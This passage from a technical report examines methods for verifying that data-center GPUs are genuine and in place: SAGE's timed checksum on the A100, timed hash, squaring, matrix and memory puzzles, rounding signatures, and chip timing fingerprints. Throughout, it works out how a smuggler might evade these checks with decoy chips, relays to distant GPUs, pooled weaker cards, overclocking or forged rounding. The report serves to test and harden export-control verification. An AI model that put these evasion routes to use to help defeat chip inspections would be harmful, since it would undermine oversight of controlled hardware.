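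Other researchers had built similar checks for small devices such as sensors, assuming that an attacker's code would either slow the device down or have no place on it to hide. Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) challenged both parts of this assumption with two attacks that worked on ordinary commercial sensors. One compressed the device's legitimate program to make room for the attacker's code, and the other was built from fragments of code already on the device.

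### How SAGE works

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to Nvidia's A100. The team, from ETH Zürich and the Saudi university KAUST, included Adrian Perrig, who had also worked on Pioneer. They wanted to protect a customer who runs confidential software on a GPU while malware may control the host computer. They avoided relying on a secret key inside the GPU because attackers had extracted such keys from other hardware.

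The verifier is a program inside an enclave, a protected area of the computer's Intel processor that other software cannot read or change. Someone outside checks the enclave first, and the enclave then checks the GPU. The enclave and the GPU are in the same machine, so a message between them takes only about 500 nanoseconds.

The enclave copies the checksum program into the GPU's memory, sends a separate random challenge to each of the A100's 108 SMs, and starts timing. Each SM uses its challenge to fill its registers, the small, fast storage that holds the numbers a processor is working on. It then runs 2,048 copies of the calculation, called threads, at the same time. Each thread uses its running total to choose which part of the program's memory to read next, then adds what it reads to the total. Every step depends on the steps before it, so nobody can skip ahead or prepare answers before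 the challenge arrives.

At the end, the GPU combines all the totals into one 32-bit number, according to Ivanov and colleagues' conference slides, so the chance of guessing it is about one in 4.3 billion. The enclave does the same calculation and checks that the GPU's answer is correct and arrived on time. If so, the GPU and the enclave agree on a temporary key, and from then on the GPU's program accepts only commands that carry it.

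### Keeping the whole chip busy

The program has to be time-optimal, meaning that no other program gets the same answer sooner. Otherwise a cheat could run the faster version and use the time saved to forge an answer. The program also has to keep the entire chip busy, because a cheat could use any idle part for other work.

SAGE's checksum program uses all 65,536 registers in each SM by giving 32 to each of its 2,048 threads. A cheat who needs one more register has to keep a number in slower memory, which takes about 30 clock cycles to reach instead of 4.

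Waiting is harder to eliminate. Reading from the GPU's main memory takes 250 to 500 ticks, and an SM that sat idle during that time could run a cheat's code. GPUs process threads in groups of 32, called warps. An SM holds 64 warps and can advance four of them on each tick, so each warp gets a turn every 16 ticks. A warp can therefore wait 15 ticks per useful instruction without leaving the SM idle, and needs about 17 such instructions to cover a 250-tick wait. SAGE fills the wait with additions and shifts (moving a number's bits left or right) that also change the final answer.

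Nvidia publishes little about the instructions its GPUs execute, so the team worked out their format and wrote a tool to generate them. The resulting code ran about 230 percent faster than the same calculation prepared with Nvidia's tools at their highest optimization setting. If a verifier based the deadline on code from Nvidia's tools, a chip with a third of the A100's speed could pass by running hand-tuned code.

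Nobody has proved that SAGE's program is time-optimal. The 2022 preprint *SAGE* argued that no one could improve the program because it already ran at the GPU's peak speed, but a shorter series of steps might produce the same answer. By 2023 the SAGE team had acknowledged that long runs of shifts might have shortcuts, and said they had broken up the runs with random memory reads. They also said that a proof would require a different method, developed by Gligor and Woo. That method assumes a simplified model of a computer and can take minutes to run.

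### A margin of 0.2 milliseconds

The basic version of the program repeats a loop of 428 instructions 100,000 times. Since 64 warps share four instruction slots per clock tick, one pass takes 428 × 64 / 4 = 6,848 ticks, and the full run takes about 685 million. At the A100's top rated speed of 1.41 billion ticks per second, that is 0.486 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues measured an average of 0.4941 seconds, leaving the chip very little time for anything else.

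Over 100 runs, the time had a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. The team set the deadline at 0.4964 seconds, 2.5 standard deviations above the average. They expected an honest GPU to miss it about 0.5 percent of the time, in which case the enclave would repeat the test. Adding a single instruction that does nothing raised the average to 0.4977 seconds, and even the fastest run, at 0.4966 seconds, missed the deadline by 0.2 milliseconds.

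The table shows the four versions that the team timed. Two of them use self-modifying code, explained below.

| Version | Instructions per pass | Share of peak speed | GPU time | Time to check the answer on an Intel processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 428 | 99% | 0.4941 s | 102 s |
| Basic with one extra instruction | 429 | 98% | 0.4977 s | 102 s |
| Self-modifying | 8,342 | 75% | 0.1309 s | 47 s |
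| Self-modifying with an inner loop | 8,342, plus an inner loop of 216 | 100% | 12.40 s | 2,337 s |

Checking an answer takes far longer than producing it when the verifier repeats the GPU's work on a CPU. An AMD CPU took 21.6 seconds, 44 times as long as the A100. Shankar and colleagues raised the same objection to the 2003 scheme. If an inspector gave each of 10,000 GPUs its own challenges, one Intel CPU would need almost 12 days to check the answers. The inspector could calculate the expected answers before the visit or bring a trusted A100 to calculate them.

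### Running an altered copy

The 0.2-millisecond margin applies to the basic version, which has a known weakness. An attacker can run an altered program and still return the correct checksum by computing it over an intact copy of the original kept elsewhere in the GPU's memory.

To prevent this, the team made the program rewrite one of its own instructions on every pass, using the current value of the checksum. A cheat would have to make the same change in both copies, which takes time. But an SM keeps recently used instructions in a cache, a small store close to its circuits, and keeps running the old version of an instruction until the cache discards it. On the A100, the only way to force this is to run enough other instructions to overflow the cache. The loop therefore grew from 428 instructions to 8,342, and the GPU lost a quarter of its speed waiting for new ones.

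Ivanov and colleagues didn't report how much this version's time varies or how it responds to an extra instruction. If the variation stayed in proportion to the run time, the deadline would be about 0.46 percent above the average, which would leave room for 38 extra instructions on each pass. The idle quarter might leave room for many more. An inner loop restored the full speed, but the run then took 12 seconds and the Intel processor needed 39 minutes to check it, which the team considered impractical. They suggested that Nvidia could solve this by adding an instruction that clears the instruction cache, since the A100 already has one for the data cache.

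This weakness matters a great deal to a customer with confidential software, but less to an inspector looking for decoys, because an A100 running altered software is still an A100. The inspector needs to know whether something other than an A100 could have produced the right answer.

### When the owner is the cheat

SAGE was designed for machines with honest owners. In the 2023 paper, the team trusts the owner to know which GPU is installed and defends only against remote attackers who change software. The preprint's attacker could also handle the hardware but not attack the GPU chip itself. A smuggler, however, owns the machine and chooses what to plug into it.

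The smuggler also has physical control of the enclave. The team excluded physical attacks on Intel's enclaves, but TEE.fail, the attack described earlier, can recover an Intel processor's attestation key. With a stolen key, a smuggler could run a fake enclave that reports success. A visiting inspector could avoid this by attaching the GPU to a computer they brought.

SAGE also requires the verifier to know the GPU's model, number of cores and clock speed, which a decoy check is supposed to establish. A correct answer within the time limit shows only that some hardware did a certain amount of integer arithmetic. The checksum doesn't use the tensor cores, and it reads no more than about 2 megabytes of memory.

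A gaming card might therefore pass. Nvidia's RTX 3090 Ti, from the same generation as the A100, has only 84 SMs, but they run at up to 1.86 billion ticks per second. That gives it 156 billion SM-ticks per second, against 152 billion for the A100. A forger would have to divide the work of 108 SMs among 84, which might take longer than the deadline allows. Ivanov and colleagues had no reason to try this, because they assumed the verifier already knew the model. A test that also filled the A100's 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory would rule out the gaming card, which has 24.

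A chip that takes 5 percent longer than an A100 can finish in time if its owner overclocks it by 5 percent, and it has to run at that speed for only half a second. The inspector can't rely on the clock speed the server reports. On a genuine A100, each extra percent of clock speed makes room for about four hidden instructions on every pass.

Genuine chips also vary in speed, which makes a tight deadline hard to keep. SAGE's deadline is only half a percent above the average time, and the team did not report how much the time varies between A100s. In the cluster study described earlier, GPUs of the same model differed by 8 percent on average when they ran whole applications. Checksum times may vary less if the checksum doesn't push chips to their power limits. But if they varied by 8 percent, many genuine A100s would miss SAGE's deadline. Extending the deadline by 8 percent would let them pass,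 but it would also give a cheater an extra 40 milliseconds.

### Help from another GPU

A relay could use those 40 milliseconds to reach a GPU 4,000 kilometers away, since each millisecond of round-trip time allows 100 kilometers of distance. Even under the original deadline, an average run finishes 2.3 milliseconds early, so a decoy could often pass by forwarding the challenge to another A100 up to about 230 kilometers away.

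A faster helper can be much farther away. The H100's clock can run at 1.98 billion ticks per second. If its SMs did as much of the checksum per tick as the A100's, it would finish in about 0.35 seconds. That would leave 144 milliseconds for the signal, enough for a round trip to a GPU 14,400 kilometers away, so a decoy in Malaysia could use an H100 anywhere in China.

Ivanov and colleagues call this a proxy attack. In their preprint, they assumed that the checksum runs on the fastest GPU available. To detect a remote GPU, they proposed shortening the run until the network delay is longer than the time the remote GPU can save. Based on clock speed alone, an H100 would save 29 percent of the run time. A signal takes 1 millisecond to travel 100 kilometers and back, so to detect an H100 at that distance, the run must last less than about 3.5 milliseconds, or 700 passes instead of 100,000.

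A run that short is harder to time precisely, because starting the program on the GPU and returning the answer take up a larger share of it, and the time those steps take can vary. The extra instruction that added 3.6 milliseconds to the full run would add only about 0.025 milliseconds. The verifier would be less able to detect altered software, which is probably a good trade when the concern is a decoy.

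A short deadline can't rule out a helper in the same building, because contacting it adds only a few microseconds. A server with eight labeled slots could contain one real A100 that answers for all eight. For machines with several GPUs, Ivanov and colleagues proposed testing the most powerful first and keeping control of each one while testing the next. An inspector can get a similar result by challenging all eight at once, since a single A100 would take about eight times as long to answer. In a data center, the inspector would have to challenge every GPU close enough to help another at once, or the same few chips could answer for one rack after another.

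Every A100 gives the same answer to the same challenge, so SAGE can't show which A100 replied, and a borrowed one would pass. Shankar and colleagues had noted the same limit in the 2003 test, which could not distinguish two identical machines running the same software.

### Moving to newer chips

SAGE's program is specific to the A100's design. Ivanov and colleagues expected that small changes would adapt it to Volta and Turing, two older Nvidia generations whose instructions have nearly the same format. Anyone adapting it to the H100 would have to work out that chip's instructions, fill its registers and rebalance the loop, and then show again that no faster program exists. Nvidia could do this most easily because it has the documentation.

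The H100 also has a hardware alternative, the attestation key described earlier. Ivanov and colleagues recommended using hardware and software attestation together, because an attacker would then have to defeat both.

Combining the timed checksum with a key check would catch a decoy that has only a copied key, because a small computer can't compute the checksum in half a second. To pass both tests, the smuggler would also need a fast GPU, either on site or close enough to answer before the deadline. If only another H100 were fast enough, the smuggler would have to leave behind a chip worth as much as the one taken, but if a gaming card could compute the checksum in time, the decoy would cost far less than the smuggled chip.

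## Timed compute and memory puzzles on the T4 and H100

SAGE's checksum leaves the tensor cores and nearly all of the memory idle, and buyers of smuggled chips pay mainly for those parts. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes four timed puzzles that together exercise a GPU's ordinary cores, tensor cores and memory. The team ran them on Nvidia's H100 and on its T4, a small data-center GPU from 2018 with 16 GB of memory.

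Monfared and colleagues wanted to know whether an outsider can tell that a GPU is busy, perhaps with a model its owner has not declared, when neither the computer's nor the GPU's own reports can be trusted. They did not set out to detect decoys. A GPU that is running something else answers a puzzle late, so they used lateness as the signal. They call their measurements statistical indicators and do not claim they are proof. They set no formal pass marks and published no rates of false alarms or missed detections.

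Using the puzzles to detect decoys is therefore an inference from how they work. This use also reverses the meaning of a late answer, which would now suggest a weaker chip. A genuine H100 that is busy with a customer's model would also answer late, so an inspector would have to ask the owner to stop other work first.

### Searching for a rare hash

A hash function turns any input into a number that nobody can predict without running the function. In the hash search, the verifier sends the GPU a fresh random value and a target. The GPU combines the random value with one trial number after another and hashes each combination until a result falls below the target. The verifier then checks the winning number with a single hash. The team used Argon2, a hash function designed to protect passwords, which must fill a block of memory (here 1 megabyte) on every try, so the search occupies the GPU's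 memory as well as its cores.

Each try succeeds with the same small probability p, whatever happened before. If the GPU makes R tries per second, its solving time follows an exponential distribution with rate λ = R × p. The average time is 1/λ, and the chance that the GPU is still searching after time t is e^(−λt). On a T4, the times for 1,000 solutions at difficulty 2¹³, or an average of one success in 8,192 tries, followed this distribution. A small language model running on the same T4 slowed the search, and a larger one slowed it more.

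Solving times follow an exponential distribution, so they vary widely. About 5 percent of an honest chip's solutions take more than three times its average, and a chip with half the speed beats that average 39 percent of the time. The verifier therefore has to add up the times of many solutions, and the team recommends at least 20. If the verifier accepts a 5 percent chance of rejecting an honest chip, the team's formula limits the total time for 20 solutions to 27.9 times the honest average, and a half-speed chip passes about 7 percent of the time. With 100 solutions, the half-speed chip's chance of passing falls below one in a million.

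The H20 is harder to catch this way because hashing runs on the ordinary cores rather than the tensor cores, which are far slower on the H20 than on the H100. The H20's ordinary 32-bit speed is two-thirds of the H100's, at 44 trillion operations per second (Wccftech) against 67 trillion (NVIDIA). If hashing speed follows the 32-bit figures, an H20 would pass the 20-solution test more than a third of the time. Requiring more solutions would expose it but would also fail some genuine chips, since the slowest GPUs in the cluster study described earlier also ran at two-thirds of the typical speed.

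### A chain of squarings

Trying twice as many numbers at once halves the time of a hash search, but the squaring puzzle contains work that nobody can split up this way. The GPU squares a number g, divides by a large fixed number N and keeps the remainder, then does the same to the remainder, for T squarings in total. Each squaring needs the result of the one before. The final result is the remainder when g^(2^T) is divided by N. Anyone who knows N's two prime factors can skip most of the steps, so the prover must not know them.

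A method by the cryptographer Benjamin Wesolowski lets the verifier check the result without repeating the chain. Both sides derive a prime number q from a hash of the inputs and the result. The GPU then sends a second number, π, which is g raised to the whole-number part of 2^T/q. The verifier raises π to the power q, multiplies by g raised to the remainder, and checks that this equals the claimed result. For example, with T = 3 the claimed result is g⁸. If q is 3, then 8 divided by 3 is 2 with a remainder of 2, so π is g², and (g²)³ × g² = g⁸. For a million squarings, the check takes a tiny fraction of the work of repeating them.

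The team ran 256 separate chains at once on the T4, with 100 runs at each length. The times grew almost in proportion to chain length and clustered much more tightly than in the hash search, so one run is more informative than one hash solution. But the squarings also use only the ordinary cores, so they reveal little about an AI chip's main strength. Nobody can split a single chain, but a cheat can give half of the 256 chains to a second chip.

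### Multiplying matrices and checking the product

Matrix multiplication makes up more than 90 percent of the arithmetic in large language models, according to Monfared and colleagues, and tensor cores do most of it. In their puzzle for these cores, the verifier sends a random seed, which the GPU expands into two random matrices, A and B. The GPU multiplies them and hashes the product C with the seed. If the hash is below a threshold, the GPU submits C as its solution. Otherwise it hashes the seed to get a new one and starts again. The solving time follows an exponential distribution, as in the hash search, but each try now includes a large matrix multiplication.

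The team used square matrices with 32,768 rows on an H100. One product takes 2 × 32,768³, or 70.4 trillion, operations. A verifier without a fast GPU can't repeat that for every chip, but a method published by the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds in 1977 makes the check cheap:

1. Pick a random column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
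4. Reject C if the two answers differ.

If C is correct, the answers always agree, because A × (B × r) is the same as (A × B) × r. If C is wrong, they differ for at least half of the possible columns r. For example, let A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], where the semicolon separates rows. The true product is [19 22; 43 50]. Suppose a cheat submits 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), the verifier gets (22, 50) from A and B but (22, 51) from C, and rejects C. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the verifier misses the error. Of the four possible columns, (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error.

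In the worst case, where only one column of C is wrong, each round halves the chance of missing the error, so the team's five rounds leave a 1 in 32 chance. But a cheater saves time only by skipping a large part of the work, and if that leaves thousands of columns wrong in unrelated ways, one round will almost certainly reveal it. Each round multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes about 6.4 billion operations. Five rounds take 32 billion, about 1/2,200 as many as computing the product itself.

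GPUs round floating-point results, so the two answers can differ slightly even when the chip did everything right. The verifier can allow a small difference or use exact arithmetic. For example, it can fill the matrices with 8-bit integers, which the H100's tensor cores can also multiply. A sum of 32,768 such products is at most 2²⁹, so a 32-bit total holds it without rounding.

The product C is also large, about 4.3 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, and takes more than three seconds to send over a 10-gigabit network. If the deadline included the transfer, the timing would mostly reflect network speed. The GPU could instead return a short hash of C before the deadline and send C itself afterward. The verifier should choose r only after receiving the hash, because a cheat who knew r could construct a wrong C that passes the check.

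On the H100, solving times followed the exponential curve at both difficulty levels tested. Running a language model at the same time slowed the GPU, and larger models slowed it more.

### Sixty gigabytes that must stay on the chip

In the memory residency test, the verifier loads the H100 with 60 GB of random data, three-quarters of its memory. Random data can't be compressed or recalculated, so the prover has to keep all of it. The verifier then waits for a random time of up to two minutes and sends fresh random numbers. The GPU hashes them together with the stored data, again using Argon2, and returns one short digest. A GPU that has moved the data to the host computer's memory has to fetch it over a much slower connection.

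The team ran 550 tests with the data on the chip or in the host's memory. Response times differed by more than 350 milliseconds, and the two groups were easy to tell apart, even when the challenge came over a network. The largest language model the team ran alongside the test, with 72 billion parameters, didn't fit in the remaining memory. It pushed part of the data out to the host, and the answers came back visibly later.

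At its rated speed, an H100 reads 60 GB from its own memory in 18 milliseconds. Its connection to the host carries about 64 GB per second in each direction, so fetching the same amount from the host would take around 940 milliseconds. The measured gap is smaller, so each challenge probably read only part of the data.

An H20 would pass easily, because its memory is faster than the H100's. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that it is 20 percent faster than the H100 at running trained models, where memory speed matters most. An A100 with 80 GB would take 30 milliseconds to read the data, only 12 more than the H100, and would pass under any deadline set to distinguish on-chip from off-chip memory. The test would mainly catch single gaming cards, which have too little memory.

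The team also measured how the puzzles affected the chip's power use, memory and speed over ten minutes while it ran language models. Hash search, squaring and matrix multiplication, which ran continuously, all raised power use and took up memory. Hash search and squaring also noticeably slowed the models. The residency test barely affected power or speed, but it filled 60 GB of the chip's memory with random data, leaving only 20 GB for models. These effects matter for permanent monitoring, which the team had in mind, but an inspector looking for decoys needs the chip for only a minute or so and can then erase the data.

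### A deadline that separates three chips

The matrix puzzle comes closest to testing what export rules control, so a deadline for it is worth calculating. Here the verifier asks for one product of the size the team used, instead of a random number of tries. Dividing 70.4 trillion operations by a chip's peak speed gives the shortest possible time, as in the laboratory example. The real speeds come from *gpu_benchmark*, mag-'s collection of speed tests on the code-sharing site GitHub, which lists the median speeds that chips reached on matrix multiplication but has no figure for the H20. The H100 PCIe in the table is a plug-in card with half the power limit of the standard H100. Its peak speed comes from Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications*.

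| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Time at peak | Measured speed | Time at measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 71 ms | 821 | 86 ms |
| H100 PCIe | 756 | 93 ms | 500 | 141 ms |
| A100 | 312 | 226 ms | 268 | 263 ms |
| H20 | 148 | 475 ms | – | – |

The deadline has to be later than the slowest genuine H100 and earlier than the fastest possible A100. A typical H100 needs 86 milliseconds, and one that is 1.5 times slower needs 129. A deadline of 150 milliseconds lets both pass and leaves the slower one about 20 milliseconds to start the program and hash the product. An A100 needs at least 226 milliseconds, so its owner would have to overclock it by half to meet the deadline, and the H20 is three times too slow.

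The H100 PCIe barely meets the deadline at its measured speed, and a slower unit would miss it, so the verifier needs to know which version of the H100 it is testing. A verifier who expects the PCIe card could extend the deadline to 200 milliseconds, which an A100 would still miss.

### Several weaker chips answering as one

A single A100 misses the deadline, but two working together can meet it. Each row of the product depends on one row of A and all of B, so two A100s can each build the matrices from the seed and calculate half of the rows. At their measured speed they would finish in 131 milliseconds. Sending one half of the product to the other chip over Nvidia's fast links adds about 7 milliseconds, which still leaves them within the deadline. Four H20s could do it in 119 milliseconds at peak speed, though in practice a cheater might need five. Three RTX 4090 gaming cards, at 179 trillion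 operations per second each in mag-'s tests, would need 131 milliseconds plus the time to combine their results.

A tighter deadline only raises the number of chips needed to pass. At 100 milliseconds, two A100s fail and three pass, but some slow H100s also fail. Wccftech reported in 2024 that an H20 cost about $12,000, so four would cost $48,000. That was more than the price of an H200 in China in late 2025, but less than half the price a year later, so the swap could still be profitable.

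Monfared and colleagues show in an appendix that pooling works in the hash search because the tries per second of all the processing units add up. They were describing threads on one GPU, but the same arithmetic applies to threads on several. Another reason their matrix puzzle is easy to split among chips is that each new seed depends only on the previous seed, so a cheat can compute the first ten seeds up front and give each to a different chip. If each seed also depended on the previous product, the chips would have to cooperate on every product and exchange gigabytes each time. That would slow down a pool of gaming cards, which have no fast links, but hardly affect linked H20s.

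The residency test is harder for some pools to pass. Three gaming cards with 24 GB each could hold the 60 GB between them, but if each read depends on the last and can land anywhere in the data, two reads in three would have to come from another card over a slow connection. Running the matrix and memory tests together is stricter still, because a substitute would need fast arithmetic and a large memory at the same time. The matrices take up about 9 GB, so they fit in an H100 alongside the 60 GB.

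### The same GPU in another place

The team accepts that an identical GPU elsewhere can solve the puzzles, because they were concerned that a weaker or different kind of machine might do the work. A smuggler's relay, however, would send the puzzles to an identical GPU elsewhere.

The 150-millisecond deadline leaves an ordinary H100 about 64 milliseconds to spare, enough for a round trip to a chip 6,400 kilometers away. So a relay in Singapore could use an H100 in Shenzhen, 2,600 kilometers away. In the residency test, if the verifier sets the deadline in the middle of the 350-millisecond gap, the real chip can be up to 17,500 kilometers away, as long as it holds the 60 GB. In the hash search, solving times vary enough to hide a few dozen milliseconds of delay.

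Smaller matrices help because the work shrinks with the cube of their size. Using 8,192 rows instead of 32,768 makes every time in the example 64 times shorter. An H100 then answers in about 1.3 milliseconds and the deadline becomes 2.3, so the spare millisecond lets a signal travel only 100 kilometers and back. These matrices still keep the tensor cores busy, but the multiplication is harder to time precisely, as with a shortened SAGE run.

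The table shows which decoys would probably pass as an H100. The team ran all four puzzles only on genuine chips, so the entries are judgments, except for the matrix times, which follow from published speeds.

| Decoy | Hash search | Squaring chains | Matrix product in 150 ms | 60 GB residency test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| One H20 | May pass | May pass | Fails | Passes |
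| Five linked H20s | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Three RTX 4090s | May pass | May pass | Passes if results combine quickly | Probably fails |
| Relay to an H100 | Passes | Passes | Passes up to 6,400 km away | Passes with a loose deadline |
| A borrowed H100 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

### Rounding errors as a signature

The verifier can learn more from the matrix puzzle by checking the answer as well as the time. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A tensor core adds several products at a time in an order fixed by its circuits. The A100's tensor core adds eight products to a running total in one step and cuts off any digits that don't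 fit in a 26-bit window. *EigenAI* (2026) notes that the circuits differ between generations such as the A100 and the H100. The last digits of a long calculation can therefore reveal the kind of chip that did it.

Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, used this to help customers who pay for a language model on an H100 and suspect the provider is using something cheaper. They asked the model for random words, collected the probabilities it assigned to candidate words, and trained a simple classifier on patterns in the digits of those probabilities. They assumed the customer knows the model and can run it on the candidate GPUs for comparison.

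With everything else fixed, the classifier always told an A100 from an RTX A6000, an Nvidia workstation card. In a harder test, it had to identify one of 18 combinations of three GPUs, two 16-bit number formats and three software versions, using 256 requests for each. It was right 83.9 percent of the time, against 5.6 percent for guessing. It made no mistakes with one number format and was right on 64 to 74 percent of requests with the other. Some of those errors may have been in identifying the software version rather than the GPU. When the classifier only had to tell two GPUs apart, regardless of software version, it was right 98.5 percent of the time.

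The method could not distinguish the Quadro RTX 8000 from the GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, two GPUs of the same generation, because their results were identical. It may also fail to distinguish an H20 from an H100, since both are Hopper chips and probably round in the same way, but Zhang and colleagues did not test an H20. They also found that results changed with the batch size (the number of requests a GPU handles at once), so the customer needs comparison data for each batch size. A provider can hide the signature by randomly changing a few digits.

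An inspector is in a stronger position than such a customer because the inspector chooses the calculation, software and batch size, and can require an exact answer, so a prover who adds noise fails. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that requiring exact answers is realistic. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran language models repeatedly on rented GPUs. With the same GPU model, software and batch size, the results matched to the last bit, except where the software let threads add their results in whatever order they finished. A100s from two cloud companies gave identical results, even though only one was a plug-in card. A large change in Nvidia's software altered the results by 1 to 5 percent, so the inspector should bring the program instead of relying on the one installed.

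The rounding signature rules out some of the pools in the table. Two A100s would finish the matrix product in time, but they round differently from an H100, so the hash of their answer would not match. RTX 4090s should fail for the same reason. Five H20s would probably pass, since dividing the work by rows doesn't change the order in which the numbers in any one row are added. The signature also requires arithmetic that rounds. The exact 8-bit version of the puzzle makes Freivalds' check cleaner, but it has no signature because every chip gives the same answer.

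Monfared and colleagues also propose turning the signature into a key that scrambles the 60 GB of data before the residency test. A GPU of the wrong model would derive the wrong key and give wrong answers. The researchers don't consider this a secure link between the data and the chip.

### Forging the signature

Rounding follows fixed rules, so software can imitate it. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the rounding of the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In one test on part of a small language model, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched those from a real GPU exactly. A decoy with this program would produce the right digits without containing any of these chips.

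A decoy that imitates the GPU's rounding would be slow. Cankaya assumes that a large server processor, AMD's EPYC 9965, sustains about 16 trillion operations per second, and that imitating the GPU's order of additions makes the work at least ten times slower. At that rate, the 70.4-trillion-operation product takes at least 43 seconds, almost 300 times the deadline. Imitating an H100 on an A100 would be faster, but with the same tenfold slowdown it would still take more than two seconds. The signature is therefore weak evidence in a test without a time limit, such as a questionnaire the owner fills in overnight, but stronger in a timed test, where the decoy needs both the right rounding and enough speed.

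Cankaya wrote the program for verifiers, and an inspector could use it too. Someone without an H100 could compute the correct hashes on a few ordinary servers the week before a visit, then check each answer on the spot without Freivalds' method or the 4.3-gigabyte matrix.

The exact match that makes this possible also means that a borrowed chip of the right model would pass, as with SAGE. To catch a borrowed chip, an inspector has to measure something that differs from one H100 to another, such as how long each takes to reach different parts of its memory.

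## Telling chips apart by their timing

A program that times a chip closely enough can fingerprint it, because manufacturing makes some transistors and wires slightly faster than others and Nvidia switches off different blocks on different dies. A fingerprint would expose a borrowed chip. The rounding signature can't do this because it identifies only the chip's model, as Monfared and colleagues point out.

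The method began in research on online privacy. Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022) tested in *DRAWNAPART* whether a website could recognize one visitor's computer among others with the same parts and software. Their script had the graphics processor draw several points at once, with a slow calculation for only some of them, so the total time depended on which blocks of the processor handled those points. They varied which points got the slow calculation and trained a classifier on the times. It picked the right machine from ten PCs with Nvidia's GTX 1650 gaming card 95.8 percent of the time. When the team swapped the processors of two older PCs, whose graphics were built into the processor, the classifier's labels moved with the processors. It still identified the PCs correctly when the team swapped their hard drives.

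They also tried a faster approach. The blocks raced for a shared lock, and the script recorded the order in which they got it. This took 150 milliseconds and picked the right one of ten PCs 98 percent of the time. In *LockedApart*, Laor and Oren ran a similar race on six PCs with GTX 1650 cards and found it 16 times as fast as the original method and 1.5 times as accurate. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025) had threads race to raise a shared counter, and their classifier picked the right one of 500 devices 70 percent of the time. Tee and Happel adapted this counter race for governed chips.

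### A race that starts from a seed

In this version, every SM on the GPU takes part in each round. One thread in each SM waits for a short time, then reads a shared counter and adds one to it in a single step that no other thread can interrupt. The first SM to arrive reads the lowest number, the next reads one more, and so on. The order depends on how long each thread waited and how quickly its request reached the counter, and that speed varies from chip to chip. At intervals the program makes all the SMs wait for one another, which changes the order further. The numbers the SMs read over many rounds are the fingerprint.

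As with a ping, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called the seed, each time so that the holder can't replay an old answer. The program uses the seed to choose which thread races in each SM and how long that thread waits, so one chip gives a different answer to each seed. Tee and Happel ran 16 seeds on each of eight GPUs and found that answers to different seeds were clearly farther apart than repeated answers to the same seed.

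The holder could run every possible seed before moving the chip. The simplified code in the paper stores the seed as an ordinary integer, which normally has 32 bits and so about 4.3 billion possible values. At 2.9 seconds a run, running them all would take almost 400 years, and a year of preparation would cover only about 0.25% of them. The holder can't share the work among several chips, because no other chip gives the same answers. This protection works only if the verifier picks seeds at random from the whole range.

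The verifier can't calculate the right answers, so each chip must first be measured. Tee and Happel call for this enrollment before the chip goes on sale. Someone runs the program on each chip with a set of random seeds and stores the results, and the verifier later uses each seed only once. The stored results are as sensitive as a secret key, because a thief who copied them could replace the chip with a small computer that looks up the answer to each seed.

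### Twenty-four rented H200s

To compare two fingerprints, the verifier subtracts them number by number and adds up the differences, ignoring their signs. Suppose chip A's stored fingerprint is (0, 2, 1, 3) and chip B's is (3, 1, 0, 2), and today's answer is (0, 1, 2, 3). The distance to A is 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and the distance to B is 3 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the answer probably came from A. This is simpler than training a classifier, and an inspector can explain the result to a chip's owner.

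Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through the cloud marketplace vast.ai and ran the race ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs for enrollment and the other two as later checks, then matched each check to the nearest enrolled run with the same seed. Using one run gave the 98.8 percent accuracy mentioned earlier, and taking the better match of two gave 100 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the second figure extends down to 98.5 percent, at which the test would misidentify about 150 chips in a data center of 10,000.

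The nearest-match rule that Tee and Happel tested always picks one of the 24 enrolled chips, even if the answer came from a chip that nobody enrolled. An inspector checking for a decoy has a record for one particular chip and needs to know whether the answer is close enough to that record. This requires a pass mark, which Tee and Happel did not set.

It is also unclear how much of the fingerprint comes from the chip rather than the server around it. Each H200 stayed in its own server, with that server's cooling and software. If the server contributes part of the pattern, a genuine chip might fail after a move to another rack, and a different H200 in the original server might come closer to passing than it should. Laor and colleagues settled this question for their PCs by swapping the processors. Nobody seems to have done the same with H200s, although a technician could do it in an afternoon.

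### How far a 2.9-second run lets a chip move

The seed prevents a holder from replaying a recorded response, but not from relaying the challenge to a chip elsewhere. Only the response time can expose a relay. A holder who runs the race faster than the verifier expects can use the time saved to move the chip farther away without responding late.

If a chip finishes a 2.9-second timed computation 1 percent faster than the verifier expects, it saves 29 milliseconds. A signal can travel 100 kilometers and back in a millisecond, so the chip could be 2,900 kilometers farther away and still answer on time. That is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. To keep this extra distance below 100 kilometers, the verifier would have to know the fastest possible run time to within 1 millisecond, or 0.03 percent.

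Saving 1 percent may not be difficult. The simplified code begins with a warm-up whose results don't go into the fingerprint. A cheat could skip this step by keeping the chip warm before the seed arrives. The verifier can prevent that by sending the seed only after the warm-up, but overclocking is harder to prevent. If an H200's owner raised its clock from 1.83 billion ticks per second, the speed that Nvidia's rating assumes, to 1.98 billion, the highest setting on an H100, the run would take about 0.22 seconds less. That would hide 22,000 kilometers, more than the distance between any two places on Earth. Tee and Happel name overclocking as a risk but did not test whether the fingerprint survives it.

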